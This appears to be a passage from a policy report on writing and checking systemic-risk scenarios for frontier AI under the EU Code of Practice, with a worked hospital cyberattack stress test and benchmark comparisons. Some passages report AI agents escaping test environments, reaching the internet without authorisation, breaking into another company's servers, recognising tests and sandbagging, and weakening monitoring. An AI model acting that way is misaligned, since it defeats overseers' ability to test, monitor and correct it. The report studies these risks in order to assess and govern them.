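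Ros finds that an assessor can leave out the context phase and study the damage regardless of its cause. This saves AI providers work. Criminals, a misaligned agent and a botched update could all make the same records program fail, with much the same consequences for patients, so one stress test of the later steps would serve several scenarios. The context still matters for estimating uplift, because the model causes only some of these failures.

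Based on the evidence available in 2020, Ros thought a systemic event in finance was conceivable, but only if several amplifiers coincided and the system's defences failed. Operational disruption that spreads between firms would probably not be enough unless financial losses or a loss of confidence also spread. Ros also conceded that measuring the impact remained mostly a matter of judgement.

The ESRB has since become more worried. Its *Warning on systemic cyber risks stemming from frontier artificial intelligence models* (2026), adopted on 25 June, concerns models that can find software flaws and write working attacks in minutes or hours. Experts used to need days or weeks, and software makers often had 90 days to fix a flaw before its discoverer made it public. The ESRB calls the change a "collapse of defensive time buffers". If many urgent patches arrive at once, a bank must either stay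 exposed or install them with less testing, which can itself cause outages.

The warning also covers dependence on a small number of AI providers, cloud companies and widely used software components. The ESRB expects AI to strengthen defenders too, but thinks attackers will gain more in the short to medium term. It raised its rating of systemic cyber risk from "elevated" in March to "severe" in June, according to *ESRB*, a summary by the law firm CMS.

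The ESRB's warning is about finance, but a hospital scenario can use the mechanism it describes because hospitals face the same choice about patches. An outage in a hospital can delay treatment. The warning contains no probabilities, so it can't supply numbers for the scenario.

### Stressing the hospital scenario

Suppose the model finds a flaw in a records program that many hospital operators use, and criminals share a working attack before the maker has a patch. More groups join in because others have done the hard part, so their number rises from 30 to 90. Hospitals also cope worse, because the same specialists can't restore everybody's systems at once. The probability of disruption therefore rises from 0.5 to 0.9. With everything else as before, the annual harm is

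90 × 5 × (0.7 × 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.6) × €4m = 450 × 0.189 × €4m ≈ €340m.

This is more than five times the expected €63m. The extra groups alone would add €126m and the worse disruption alone about €50m, which sum to about €176m. Both changes together add €277m, because each extra attack is also more likely to stop a hospital from working. An assessor who tested the two changes separately and added the results would underestimate the increase by about €100m.

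The scenario still assumes, optimistically, that neighbouring hospitals can take urgent cases as easily as before, although the same flaw may have hit them too. If the probability of lasting harm rose from 0.6 to 0.8, the total would be about €454m.

A reverse stress test starts from the other end. Suppose the provider considers €500m a year unacceptable. At the success rates in the €340m scenario, an average attempt causes 0.189 × €4m = €0.756m of harm, so the limit corresponds to

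€500m / €0.756m ≈ 661 attempts a year.

That would take 132 groups making five attempts each, or 90 groups making between seven and eight. At the original success rates, it would take about 1,190 attempts. Criminals who have automated most of the work would need little extra effort to go from five attempts to seven or eight, so the conclusion that losses stay below €500m is fragile because it depends heavily on how often criminals try.

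The same calculation can rule out some causes of reaching the limit. Worse disruption alone could not raise the total from €340m to the limit, because the total would be only €378m even if disruption were certain. Higher damage alone could raise it that far if the average per successful attack rose from €4m to about €5.9m.

### Safety margins and conditions for failure

Under Measure 4.1 of the Code, signatories must include a safety margin when they decide whether a risk is acceptable. In the text reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, the margin must account for possible changes in the source of the risk (such as a model that improves after the assessment), weaknesses in the assessment itself, and safeguards that people get round or switch off. The Code doesn't set a size for the margin or a method for calculating it.

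Measured against this list, the €340m scenario has a serious gap. It changes the criminals and the hospitals but leaves the model as it was. Suppose better tools after release raise the probability of entry from 0.7 to 0.8 and of spread from 0.5 to 0.7. The harm becomes

450 × (0.8 × 0.7 × 0.9 × 0.6) × €4m ≈ €544m,

which is over the limit. A provider that had stopped at €340m would have reported room to spare.

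The result also suggests how large the margin should be. The harm in this scenario is nearly nine times the expected figure, so a provider that takes the scenario seriously would want its central estimate to be no more than about a ninth of the limit, or roughly €56m. The estimate of €63m is slightly above that, and even with inputs this rough, a provider could hardly call the case comfortable.

The Code mentions the "historical accuracy of similar assessments" as something to consider when accounting for weaknesses in the assessment. Bank supervisors already check the accuracy of past projections. The EBA compared banks' 2023 projections of misconduct losses with their actual losses and found that banks tended to underestimate losses in the second year. An AI provider could compare its earlier predictions about attacks or its models' capabilities with what happened. If its predictions had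 usually been too optimistic, it would need a wider margin.

Measure 7.2 asks for something a reverse stress test produces directly. The Model Report must set out the "reasonably foreseeable conditions" under which the justification for accepting a risk would no longer hold. Under Measure 7.6, the arrival of one of these conditions is an example of grounds for updating the report, so it should be something the provider can observe. "More than 661 attempts a year" is a poor choice because nobody counts failed attempts reliably, and by then the losses would already be unacceptable. These would work better:

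- criminals share an attack on a widely used hospital program before a patch exists;
- police or security firms report twice as many groups attacking hospitals as a year earlier;
- with a new tool, the model completes both entry and spread in a realistic test network.

The method also works without numbers, which matters for loss of control. The assessor might start from a scenario in which an agent has spent a month undetected inside another company's servers, then ask which of the provider's claims would have to be false for this to happen. These would probably be the claims that the test environment has no route to the internet, that monitoring covers every test, and that somebody acts on the alerts. At OpenAI in July, the first two were false at the same time. A usable condition under Measure 7.2 would then be that any capable agent has run without monitoring, whether or not it did damage.

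### Where the comparison with banks fails

Bank supervisors can measure the effects of a recession, a fraud and a fall in house prices as losses of capital, and the law sets the minimum capital a bank must hold. AI providers have no equivalent measure. A provider's own money doesn't absorb the harm to a patient, and deaths, delayed operations and lost control over a model have no natural common unit. The €500m limit is a number that somebody has to choose and defend. The time a provider needs to detect misuse or cut off access is measurable, but it shows how quickly the provider can respond, not how much harm society can bear.

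Bank supervisors also know roughly what a crisis looks like. The ECB could base its target on past capital losses, and the EBA could check that the recession in its scenario was worse than the 2008 financial crisis. Frontier AI has caused few recorded losses and no recorded catastrophe, so scenario writers largely decide what "severe but plausible" means.

How harm spreads is even less well understood. Ros offers a vocabulary for contagion, but no numbers that a provider could use in a calculation. Banks have far more practice at modelling how harm spreads, yet ECB Banking Supervision found that many don't properly capture how a loss of capital can lead to a shortage of cash, or the reverse. Several banks projected no meaningful strain on their cash in scenarios that wiped out a large part of their capital.

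That finding illustrates the worst weakness of stress tests: a mild scenario produces a reassuring result whether or not the reassurance is justified. When all 64 banks stay above their capital requirements, the banks may be strong or the simulated recession may be too mild, and supervisors can at least use past crises to debate which is true. An AI provider that writes its own scenario and wants to release its model has a strong incentive to choose one mild enough to pass.

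A partial remedy is to keep raising the severity until the conclusion fails, and to report that point. Knowing that the hospital conclusion fails at 661 attempts a year is more useful to an official than knowing that it held at 450. The provider could still choose which factors to make more severe, as in the €340m scenario, where the model was left unchanged, so the official should also ask about the factors that stayed the same.

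## Problems of secrecy, rapid change and self-assessment

A scenario needs enough detail to show which factors the provider left unchanged, so that an official can ask about them. For some risks, that detail would also help an attacker. All four methods face this conflict. They also work less well because models change quickly and because each company has a narrow view and an interest in a reassuring result.

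### Details that help an attacker

A scenario is an information hazard if somebody could use it to cause the harm it describes. A good threat model of a biological attack lists the steps in order and shows which is hardest and how somebody might get past it. Expert elicitation adds specialists' views on which route is most likely to work, and a reverse stress test can show the smallest change that turns a failed attack into a catastrophe. Even an incident report can publicise a flaw that others have not yet fixed.

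Vague wording avoids the danger, but a reviewer who reads only that a novice "gets help with a difficult laboratory step" can't tell whether the provider tested the right step.

Much of a typical scenario is safe to publish, though. In the hospital example, the flaw and the code that exploits it are dangerous, but the provider could publish the order of the steps, the probabilities and most of the evidence. Biology is harder, because merely naming the bottleneck may help an attacker.

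Under Measure 7.7 of the Code, the AI Office receives the Model Report without redactions, except those that national security laws require. The public gets at most a summary, and Measure 10.2 lets signatories remove from it both details that would weaken safeguards if published and sensitive commercial information. Readers of the summary can't tell which of these reasons explains an omission.

Developers can withhold a lot of evidence for commercial reasons. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying that it could speed up other developers. When a UK parliamentary committee asked about the redactions, White (2026), Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, declined to supply the missing information and accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's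 work".

Private and public versions can also differ in tone. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic told the public in August that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, the company gave a central estimate just below two and called a higher figure plausible, so the public version left readers more certain than the company was.

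METR had at least secured the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and to say whether METR's own findings depended on them. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* takes the same approach, stating that, except where noted, no redacted information was important to its conclusions. A company gives up almost nothing by allowing such a statement, and readers learn from it how much the gaps matter.

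Tiered access gives different readers different versions of a scenario. METR (2026) sorts the information it holds into six levels of confidentiality, from public to internally siloed. A provider could similarly publish a scenario's outline, show the steps and evidence to selected researchers, and reserve the most dangerous details for the AI Office and a few assessors. The weakness is that people in the outer tiers have to trust the judgement of those in the innermost tier.

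Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, objects to that kind of trust. Cotra, who worked on METR's investigation of the Hugging Face incident, wants evaluators to publish as much of their evidence as they can, partly so that outsiders can tell a rigorous evaluator from a friendly one. The argument is strong when applied to loss of control, the risk Cotra has in mind, because evidence that a company's monitoring failed seldom contains instructions for causing harm, but it is much weaker when applied to biological weapons.

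Where the important facts are classified, as OpenAI says of nuclear weapons, the only real option is review by experts with security clearances. They can compare a scenario with what governments know and report whether it is realistic without saying why. But clearances are national, so a US company could have a scenario reviewed in Washington and then find that US law forbids it to show the AI Office the result. Measure 7.7 would allow the company to withhold it. The Code also mentions proxy evaluations, which test a model on harmless stand-ins for classified material, but someone with a clearance still has to confirm that the stand-ins resemble the real material.

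For most cyber and biological scenarios, tiered access seems the best of the three, as long as the public version states what is missing and whether the conclusion depends on it. There are too few cleared reviewers to read everything, and redaction alone lets the company choose what to hide.

### When a scenario goes out of date

The hospital scenario could become obsolete because a new model keeps track of longer tasks, because somebody releases a tool that connects the existing model to network-scanning software, or because the maker of the records program builds the model into its product. Measure 7.6 requires signatories to update the Model Report when they have reasonable grounds to believe that their case for accepting a risk has been materially undermined. The Code, as reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, gives five examples of such grounds:

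| Ground for an update | Example for the hospital scenario |
|---|---|
| A condition that the provider listed under Measure 7.2 has come about | Criminals share an attack on a widely used program before a patch exists |
| The model's capabilities, propensities or affordances change | Extra computing time lets it complete the spread step |
| Its use or its integration into products changes | The maker of the records program builds it in |
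| A serious incident or near miss involves this model or a similar one | Another company's agent breaks into a clinic |
| New developments cast doubt on the assessment | A better test reveals abilities that the old one missed |

The signatory then repeats the full assessment, including the scenarios, though it can reuse parts that are still appropriate. If it deliberately changes a model, it must finish the assessment before the changed version goes on the market. In other cases, the Code allows "a reasonable amount of time" to finish.

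Even without these triggers, signatories must update the reports on their most capable marketed models at least every six months. They can skip an update if the model falls under the exemption for similarly safe or safer models, if it has not changed, or if a more capable one will follow in less than a month.

METR found that in 2026 Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025. At that pace, a six-month cycle contains as much progress on such tasks as a full year did before. Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report assessed automated research by Claude Opus 4.6 and weaker models, but in August the UK AI Security Institute was reporting an incident in its tests of Claude Mythos 5.

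Each new model needs its own Model Report, so a company that releases models often will seldom reach the six-month limit. The limit matters more for a model that stays on sale for a long time, but the exemption for unchanged models weakens it in that case. If criminals find a much better way to use an unchanged model, only the event triggers can require the provider to reassess it, and they work only if the provider notices the event.

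Outside reviewers also have trouble keeping up. On 8 May, METR published its review of part of Anthropic's February report. On 19 May, it published its Frontier Risk Report, which covered four companies over the month ending 16 March. A new scenario may already be due by the time outsiders have commented on the previous one.

Even a much shorter cycle could miss a fast sequence of events. About six weeks passed between the unauthorised internet access at OpenAI in May and the break-in at Hugging Face. The trigger for near misses might have worked in that time, but only if OpenAI had recognised the models involved, which it was still testing, as "similar" to one it had already released.

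A provider can partly predict when a scenario will go out of date. Under Measure 1.1, signatories estimate, as a range of dates or a probability distribution if they prefer, when they will have a model that exceeds the highest risk tier they have reached. The provider could attach this estimate to every scenario that assumes the lower tier. It could also date each step of a scenario separately, since the evidence on entry and spread may be out of date once the next model arrives, while a hospital's ability to work without computers changes over years.

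### What one provider can't see

When several companies sell similar models, each can truthfully report that its own model adds little harm. In the worked example, access to a model raised the expected harm from €24m to €63m a year. If two providers sell equally capable models, each can correctly argue that if it alone withdrew, the criminals would use the other's model. Each can therefore report zero uplift, and the extra €39m appears in neither report. To show the full increase, both providers would also have to calculate uplift against a world without either model, and the AI Office would have to avoid counting the €39m twice.

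Criminals can also split an attack on a hospital between models. They might find a security flaw with one model and write the malicious code with another that has weaker safeguards, in which case neither provider's logs would show that a hospital was attacked.

The AI Office is in the best position to notice such combinations because it receives reports from every signatory. The Code's recitals encourage providers to share information, but Cotra says private sharing between competitors is very difficult, socially and legally, and finds that companies learn about one another's work mainly from what they publish. METR's Frontier Risk Report is a partial precedent, since Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all took part, but it covered AI agents used inside each company, not what the companies' models could do in combination.

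The products that other firms build on a model are also hard to see. Carey (2025), in *Regulating Uncertainty*, argues that the AI Act has a gap because it attaches systemic risk to models, while people are harmed by the systems built from them. Such a system may escape close oversight unless it falls into one of the Act's high-risk categories. The Code narrows this gap by having signatories consider the software that will foreseeably surround the model. But a provider with thousands of business customers can't foresee what all of them will build.

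Some harm occurs before a model is released. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of the finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which began much earlier in development. Apollo Research works as an embedded evaluator, so it has an interest in this argument, but OpenAI's own timeline supports it. The Code applies to development and internal use, and requires lighter tests along the way. However, the Model Report is not due until the model goes on the market, so the model may have been in internal use for months before the AI Office first reads a scenario about that use.

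### Models that suspect a test

Scenarios are based partly on tests of model behaviour, but a model that recognises a test may behave better than it otherwise would. It may also deliberately perform badly on a test of dangerous abilities, which researchers call sandbagging. The Code counts both as deception and requires signatories to minimise the risk of them during evaluations.

A small calculation shows how much evidence this can destroy. Suppose a model would take some forbidden action in 10% of ordinary tasks. If it treats tests like any other task, the chance that it passes 100 independent tests is

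0.9¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.00003, or about 1 in 38,000.

Now suppose it recognises nine tests in ten and behaves perfectly in those. It takes the forbidden action in only 1% of tests, and the chance of a clean record becomes

0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37.

In the first case, 100 clean tests would practically rule out a model this dangerous. In the second, they would hardly count against it.

Testers often learn from a model's reasoning that it suspects it is being tested, but this method is becoming less dependable. Monitoring works only if a model's actions or written reasoning reveal what it is doing. The AI Security Institute's pre-release tests indicate that several of the properties that make monitoring possible are weakening (*How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, 2 December 2026). *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026) adds that some are weakening faster than the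 institute expected. A provider that relies on test results showing no problems should therefore widen its safety margin, or at least report how often the model appeared to suspect a test.

More realistic tests would help, but they can be dangerous. In the test where Claude Mythos 5 acted against real people, the AI Security Institute had allowed internet access because a real attacker would have it. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (AI Security Institute, 2026) describes how the institute then paused its riskiest tests, tightened the controls on internet access and began monitoring runs in real time. These precautions were sensible, but a model can probably recognise a sealed and closely watched environment more easily.

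### Who decides what counts as a risk

The provider chooses the scenarios on which the release of its own model depends. Carey traces this conflict of interest to the AI Act. Carey argues that legislators used the Act's very open definition of systemic risk as a stand-in for their uncertainty about general-purpose AI. The Act leaves companies much of the decision about which risks exist and how far they extend, so the law gives the appearance of action without settling what it is meant to prevent. Carey still favours regulating these models and criticises only the concept of systemic risk.

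The criticism is overstated for the four specified risks, since no signatory can remove cyber offence or loss of control from its list by redefining it. It applies strongly to scenarios, because a company that must assess a risk still chooses which version of that risk to describe.

A self-assessment can be flawed even when nobody is hiding anything. METR (2026) reviewed the part of Anthropic's February Risk Report that rated the risk from automated research as very low. METR found that the underlying staff survey was too small and too crudely worded to show much, and that the summary counted one missing answer as a "no". The report also left out a route to harm in which AI greatly speeds up research before being able to fully automate it. METR still agreed with the conclusion, but based on other evidence that appeared after the model's release.

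Commitment 8 tries to reduce the conflict from inside the company by dividing responsibility for systemic risk into four roles. A signatory can presume that it complies with the central measure if it fills them roughly like this:

| Role | Who holds it |
|---|---|
| Oversight | A board committee or an independent body |
| Ownership | Executives who run research or products |
| Support and monitoring, including risk assessments | An executive with no responsibility for research or products, such as a chief risk officer |
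| Assurance | A head of internal audit or similar, with outside help as appropriate |

Under this arrangement, the person in charge of risk assessments is not also responsible for releasing the product. The signatory must give the people in the four roles enough staff, money, information and computing power, and must not retaliate against employees who report systemic risks to the authorities. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) adds a detailed checklist for these roles, which it describes as the part of the commitment that most needs clarifying.

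Separating the roles makes it harder for one executive to suppress an inconvenient scenario, but everyone listed in the table except the outside helpers depends on the company's success. A chief risk officer whose scenario delays a launch by three months will have to defend it to the chief executive who wanted the launch.

### Assessors inside the company

Anthropic and OpenAI have recently let outsiders work on their premises. In October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a team from METR would have access similar to an employee's. Boero reported in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) that the team has six members and that Anthropic cannot veto what they publish. Anthropic can still redact confidential information, and it heavily redacted METR's assessment of Anthropic's research.

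OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from November, introduced four assessors with narrower tasks, namely Apollo Research, Transluce, METR and Goodfire. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a four-month investigation by six people into whether models try to subvert their own alignment or the company's controls. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of how well the company's tests capture behaviour such as deception. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised "employee level" access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reported that the pilot was much more restrictive. Apollo Research did obtain the right to explain publicly what limits it worked under.

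Embedded assessors could ask staff which scenarios they had considered and dropped, and compare the answers with the file, which no reader of a Model Report can do. But the Apollo Research and Transluce pilots both examine how models themselves misbehave, so neither would reveal that OpenAI had left out a plausible attack by criminals.

Critics also doubt that the assessors are independent. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that it is not, because METR has too few staff, shares a research centre with some AI company employees, and has no authority that Anthropic can't revoke. Anthropic's chief executive had compared embedded assessors with bank supervisors, but a bank can't remove its supervisors, whereas METR's arrangement depends on Anthropic's continued goodwill. METR lists five developers that have provided access to models and tokens (the units in which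 companies meter a model's use), and it also gives technical assistance to the AI Office. None of this shows that METR's findings are biased, and its published criticism of Anthropic's February report suggests that they aren't.

The AI Office is working on a way to judge such ties. At a workshop in July 2026, it presented experts from 19 organisations with a draft system for scoring outside evaluators on their qualifications and independence. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* states that evaluators should be free from the provider's managerial, financial or operational influence. Applied strictly, that standard could exclude embedded assessors, who cannot do their work unless the company gives them a desk, a pass and access to its models.

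The scoring system also applies to people who evaluate models, because model evaluation is the outside check the Code requires. An evaluator with a perfect score could test how well a model hacks without seeing the list of scenarios used to choose the tests.

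## Whether a shared method makes different teams agree

Outside assessors have less to gain from a reassuring answer than a provider does, but two outside teams could still study the same model and disagree. A common method might reduce that disagreement. Engineers have studied this since the 1980s by having several teams assess the same chemical plant or nuclear reactor and comparing their answers.

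### Three meanings of "comparable"

Two assessments may be comparable because they share a reporting format, follow the same procedure, or would give similar answers to the same problem. Officials can easily see whether two documents share a format. To find out whether a method produces similar answers, they need several teams to apply it to the same model, since providers with different models should get different results.

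Suppose the AI Office issued a form with boxes for the attacker, the steps, the baseline and the probability. Two teams assessing the same model could both complete it, one with five criminals as the attacker and the other with an intelligence service. Even if the AI Office also required both teams to build an event tree for the five criminals, one team might assume that the criminals can easily buy a stolen password, and the other that they have to find a software flaw. The teams would then report very different uplift.

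Essay marking has the same problem, as Boring, Hendrickson and colleagues (2008) explain in *Issues in Benchmarking Human Reliability Analysis Methods*. Two graders may have the same opinion of an essay's quality but award different grades, because the marking method doesn't specify how to turn that opinion into a grade. They may also agree on a grade that is wrong.

### Seven teams and one ammonia plant

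In the EU's ASSURANCE project (1998 to 2001), seven teams from six countries analysed the same ammonia store, which had a refrigerated tank for 15,000 tonnes, ten smaller pressurised tanks, a pipeline, and terminals for ships and trucks. *Assessment of Uncertainties in Risk Analysis of Chemical Establishments* (Lauridsen, Kozine and colleagues, 2002) reports that the teams received the same documents, visited the site together and saw the answers to one another's questions. They also agreed on assumptions and reporting formats, but each team used its own methods.

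The teams' scenarios differed substantially in detail, although every team found the most important hazards. Lauridsen and colleagues report that the teams understood "catastrophic event" and "likely event" differently, but they don't measure how much the teams' lists overlapped.

All the teams then assessed a common set of accidents. Six of them estimated how often each accident would happen, and for some accidents the highest estimate was more than 10,000 times the lowest. Much of this had little to do with engineering judgement. For a break in one pipe, two teams used nearly the same failure rate per metre, but one counted 100 metres of pipe in use for 20 hours a year and the other counted 800 metres in constant use:

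0.0000001 × 100 × 20/8,760 ≈ 0.00000002 breaks a year

0.000000088 × 800 × 1 ≈ 0.00007 breaks a year

The second estimate is about 3,000 times the first. The organisers therefore set fixed values for the lengths of pipe, the hours of use and the number of deliveries, and the teams recalculated.

| Accident | Highest estimate divided by lowest, at first | With shared inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Break in a 10-inch pipe | 20,000 | 6 |
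| Break in a 4-inch pipe | 6,800 | 44 |
| Failure at the ship unloading arm | 1,400 | 600 |
| Failure at the truck unloading arm | 25,000 | 14,000 |
| Rupture of a truck's tank | 150 | 3,100 |

Lauridsen and colleagues conclude that most estimates now differ by a factor of 10 to 100, with the truck unloading arm as the exception. Their figures are a little less encouraging, because the spread for the truck's tank grew. One team's estimate rose more than 600-fold, for no stated reason.

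For the truck unloading arm, one team divided the failure into four causes but had data for only one. Its guesses for the other three made up most of its total. Without that team, the highest estimate would have been only 40 times the lowest. A threat modelling method that requires assessors to break every step into smaller ones could have the same effect if nobody has evidence about the smaller steps.

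The teams also disagreed about what damage a "catastrophic rupture" of the refrigerated tank involved. Some assumed that the whole tank vanished and released everything at once, others that the outer concrete wall held the liquid, and one that part of the roof failed. Their estimates of how far a lethal concentration would reach ranged from 250 metres to almost 5 kilometres. Lauridsen and colleagues ranked the sources of uncertainty by how much they had contributed, and gave only the definition of the scenario the top mark of five stars.

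Teams agreed more on how to rank the accidents by likelihood than on the likelihoods themselves. All six teams that estimated frequencies put the rupture of a truck's tank among the least likely accidents. The seventh team counted how many safeguards would have to fail, without considering how reliable each one was, and put the same accident among the most likely. A shared approach therefore seems to have helped teams agree on the ranking, even where their estimates differed widely.

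### Earlier and later exercises

ASSURANCE followed a series of exercises on nuclear safety by the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's scientific service. *Insights from the benchmark exercises and impact on methodological development* (Poucet, 1991) summarises four of them, which covered the reliability of whole systems, common-cause failures, human error and accident sequences. In the exercise on common-cause failures, ten teams worked on the same set of problems from a reactor at Grohnde in Germany (*European benchmark exercise on common cause failure analysis*, 1987). The organisers hoped the series would eventually lead to agreed procedures.

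*Survey of methods used to assess human reliability* (Poucet, 1988) describes the exercise on human error, which involved fifteen teams from eleven countries. The organisers needed three rounds to get the teams to divide the operators' tasks in the same way and in enough detail to compare the results. An AI trial could easily have the same problem if one team treats "entry" as a single step and another divides it into six.

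Lauridsen and colleagues recount an early exercise on system reliability in which each team's error range was much narrower than the spread between the teams' estimates. A provider that reports a middle 90% of €20m to €200m in its Model Report has probably left out most of the uncertainty that comes from its own choice of method and assumptions.

Teams may find it easier to agree on a finished assessment than to write similar ones from scratch. *Benchmark Exercise in Quantitative Area Risk Assessment* (Fabbri, Jirsa and Contini, 2007) describes a Joint Research Centre test of this idea with ten reviewers from safety authorities and research bodies, mostly in central and eastern Europe. They reviewed an existing risk analysis of a food-processing plant that stored sulphur dioxide and ethanol. All ten had the same data, review template and software, and could change any frequencies or formulas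 they thought wrong.

Most reviewers accepted the plant's list of scenarios, but the risk estimates based on their changes still differed considerably. Fabbri and colleagues found that opinions varied at least as much as in earlier exercises in which teams did their own analysis. The reviewers spent much of their time debating accident frequencies, although the choice of formula for how exposure harms people mostly mattered more. They paid little attention to the assumption that staff would react to a leak within 20 minutes, and the organisers later showed that a slower reaction would raise the risk substantially. Officials reading a Model Report could make the same mistake if they debate how many criminal groups exist and overlook how quickly the provider would cut them off.

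### Two teams for each method

In ASSURANCE, every team used its own method, so nobody could separate the effect of the methods from that of the people using them. A later US study came closer by having two teams use each of four methods, while a ninth team used a hybrid (Liao, Forester and colleagues, 2014, *Lessons Learned from the US HRA Empirical Study*). The teams predicted how often nuclear operators would fail at certain tasks in an emergency, and the researchers compared these predictions with the performance of four real crews in a training simulator.

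For most tasks, two teams using the same method gave probabilities within about a factor of ten of each other. That is closer agreement than in much of ASSURANCE, but the tasks were different, and Liao and colleagues suggest that some analysts had learned from an earlier study. Some of the largest gaps arose because one team misunderstood the definition of a task, or because the teams had no common view of how often operators fail when conditions are good.

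The methods left many decisions to the analysts, such as how finely to divide a task and whether to assume that operators would correct their own mistakes. Liao and colleagues identify these decisions as a major source of the differences. A more detailed analysis did not necessarily give better predictions.

Teams can also agree and be wrong. In the simulator, all four crews failed the hardest task, and many teams had underestimated its difficulty. Four crews were too few to tell whether a predicted failure rate of 1% was better than one of 3%, but they were enough to reveal a mistake that several teams shared.

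### Common tests are not common scenarios

The European Banking Authority regularly has banks apply their internal models to identical portfolios, so differences in the results come from the banks' models and not from what the banks own. An equivalent for AI would have every provider assess the same scenario. A project from September 2026 takes the easier approach of giving every AI model the same tests.

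Emmerson, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2026), in *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence*, sorted 1,188 questions and tasks from 19 public benchmarks under the Code's four specified risks and ran them on 18 models. They reworded the items, partly because models may have seen the originals in training, and placed them in simulated workplaces with invented documents and instructions. Anyone can inspect the code and data, see which benchmarks a score is based on, and rerun the tests when a new model comes out. The pipeline is much more open than the safety frameworks that companies publish.

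Even with identical tests, a model's rating depends on how the analyst combines the results. Gemma 4 31B and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct both average about 72 out of 100 for safety. If only the worst answer to each item counts, Gemma scores 50 and Llama 36. Across the 18 models, counting only the worst answers lowers scores by 15 to 37 points.

Users can also choose how much a model's general capability counts against it. With a safety score *s*, a capability score *c* and a weight *w* between 0 and 1, the rating is

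*s*^(1−*w*) × (100 − *c*)^*w*.

Suppose a strong model has *s* = 80 and *c* = 60, and a weak one has *s* = 60 and *c* = 20. If capability has no weight, the strong model scores higher, at 80 to 60. If capability has a weight of one half, the strong model scores lower, at √(80 × 40) ≈ 57 to √(60 × 80) ≈ 69. Both rankings are defensible, since a well-behaved model can still do more damage if it is very capable and someone bypasses its safeguards.

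The project uses "agentic scenario" to mean a test prompt with a realistic setting, such as a consultant who asks the model for propaganda and attaches the minutes of a meeting. A systemic risk scenario would also need to cover who spreads the propaganda, how many people believe it, what harm follows and what the consultant could have done without the model. Two providers could have the same score for cyber offence and still write very different scenarios, one about hospitals and the other about power stations.

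Emmerson and colleagues accept that experts may reasonably disagree about how benchmarks relate to the wider risks, and they don't present the scores as a complete measure of systemic risk. Some readers may not realize that the scores are incomplete. In a survey of 21 users, 20 said they understood what a score represented, but only 10 said they understood what it did not represent.

### A trial for systemic risk scenarios

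A trial for AI could give every team the same case, as ASSURANCE did, and have several teams use the same method, as the US study did. Twenty teams from providers, research groups and public agencies would receive the same file on one model. The file would cover the model's test results, its safeguards, who has access to it and a fixed date for the baseline. The organisers would randomly assign ten teams to a prescribed method and let the other ten work as they liked. Each team would cover two risks, cyber offence and loss of control, without contacting the others.

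The teams would first write their scenarios. The organisers could measure the overlap between two lists as

scenarios on both lists / scenarios on at least one list.

The overlap between two teams' scenarios is the number they share divided by the total number of distinct scenarios. If one team has eight scenarios, another has ten and they share six, the overlap is 6/(8 + 10 − 6) = 0.5. Judges who don't know which team wrote each scenario would decide which ones match, using a rule chosen in advance, such as the one for merging similar scenarios in a threat model.

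A method can produce high overlap by narrowing what people think of, so overlap alone is not enough to judge it. Suppose the ten teams with the prescribed method all list the same ten scenarios, while the other teams also list ten each but come up with forty different scenarios in total. The prescribed method has produced perfect agreement but may have missed thirty scenarios. Some of those may be worthless, so the judges should also rate how plausible and severe each scenario is.

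The organisers could test for omissions more directly by hiding a known route to harm in the file. For example, they could note in an appendix that the model's biological filters don't run on contractors' traffic, as was the case at Anthropic. A good method should help more teams notice it.

In the next stage, every team would estimate the probability and severity of the same few scenarios, including the attack on the hospital operator. They would then repeat the estimates with shared values for basic inputs, such as the number of criminal groups. If most of the disagreement disappeared, as it did for the pipes in ASSURANCE, agreed inputs would matter more than an agreed procedure. Each team would also judge whether the risk was acceptable under a common limit. The model should be a borderline case, so that differences between the teams' estimates could change the verdict. They didn't in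 ASSURANCE, because every team that calculated the risk to the surrounding population found it far above the limit.

A trial with fewer than twenty teams could easily miss a real improvement. Suppose the method reduces the typical disagreement from a factor of 10 to a factor of about 3, which halves the standard deviation of the estimates' logarithms and divides their variance by four. With six teams in each group, chance alone would produce a variance ratio above 5 in 5% of trials, so a ratio of 4 would not be convincing. With ten teams in each group, that threshold falls to about 3.2. These thresholds assume that the logarithms are roughly normally distributed.

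At SaferAI's price of $10,000 per scenario with human experts, two scenarios from each of twenty teams would cost about $400,000, plus the cost of writing the lists. A pilot with four or five teams could at least reveal ambiguous instructions before the organisers used up the few available experts.

The trial can show which team is right about earlier steps, such as the outcome of an uplift study, but not about an unprecedented catastrophe. Even if the method helps teams agree about the hospital attack, it may do little to help them agree about the scenario in which an agent weakens its own monitoring, because loss of control has no equivalent of ATT&CK.

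## How common methods could be required of all providers

The teams that assessed the ammonia store used a common reporting format, but their estimates still differed enormously. Most of the estimates moved closer together when the teams used the same inputs. A regulator that wants common methods therefore has to decide what to standardise: the reporting format, the procedure, the scenarios or the numbers providers use.

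### Four degrees of standardisation

| | What becomes comparable | Cost to a provider | How a provider could evade it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting template | Which facts providers give about a scenario | Days of staff time | Fill the boxes with vague text |
| Minimum procedure | How providers look for scenarios and estimate them | Weeks of work and several outside experts | Decide on the answer, then go through the steps |
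| Shared scenarios | Results for the same event | A full assessment of each scenario for each new model | Add safeguards against those scenarios only |
| Prescribed parameters | The effect of the model itself | Little, once somebody has set the values | Be optimistic about every value left open |

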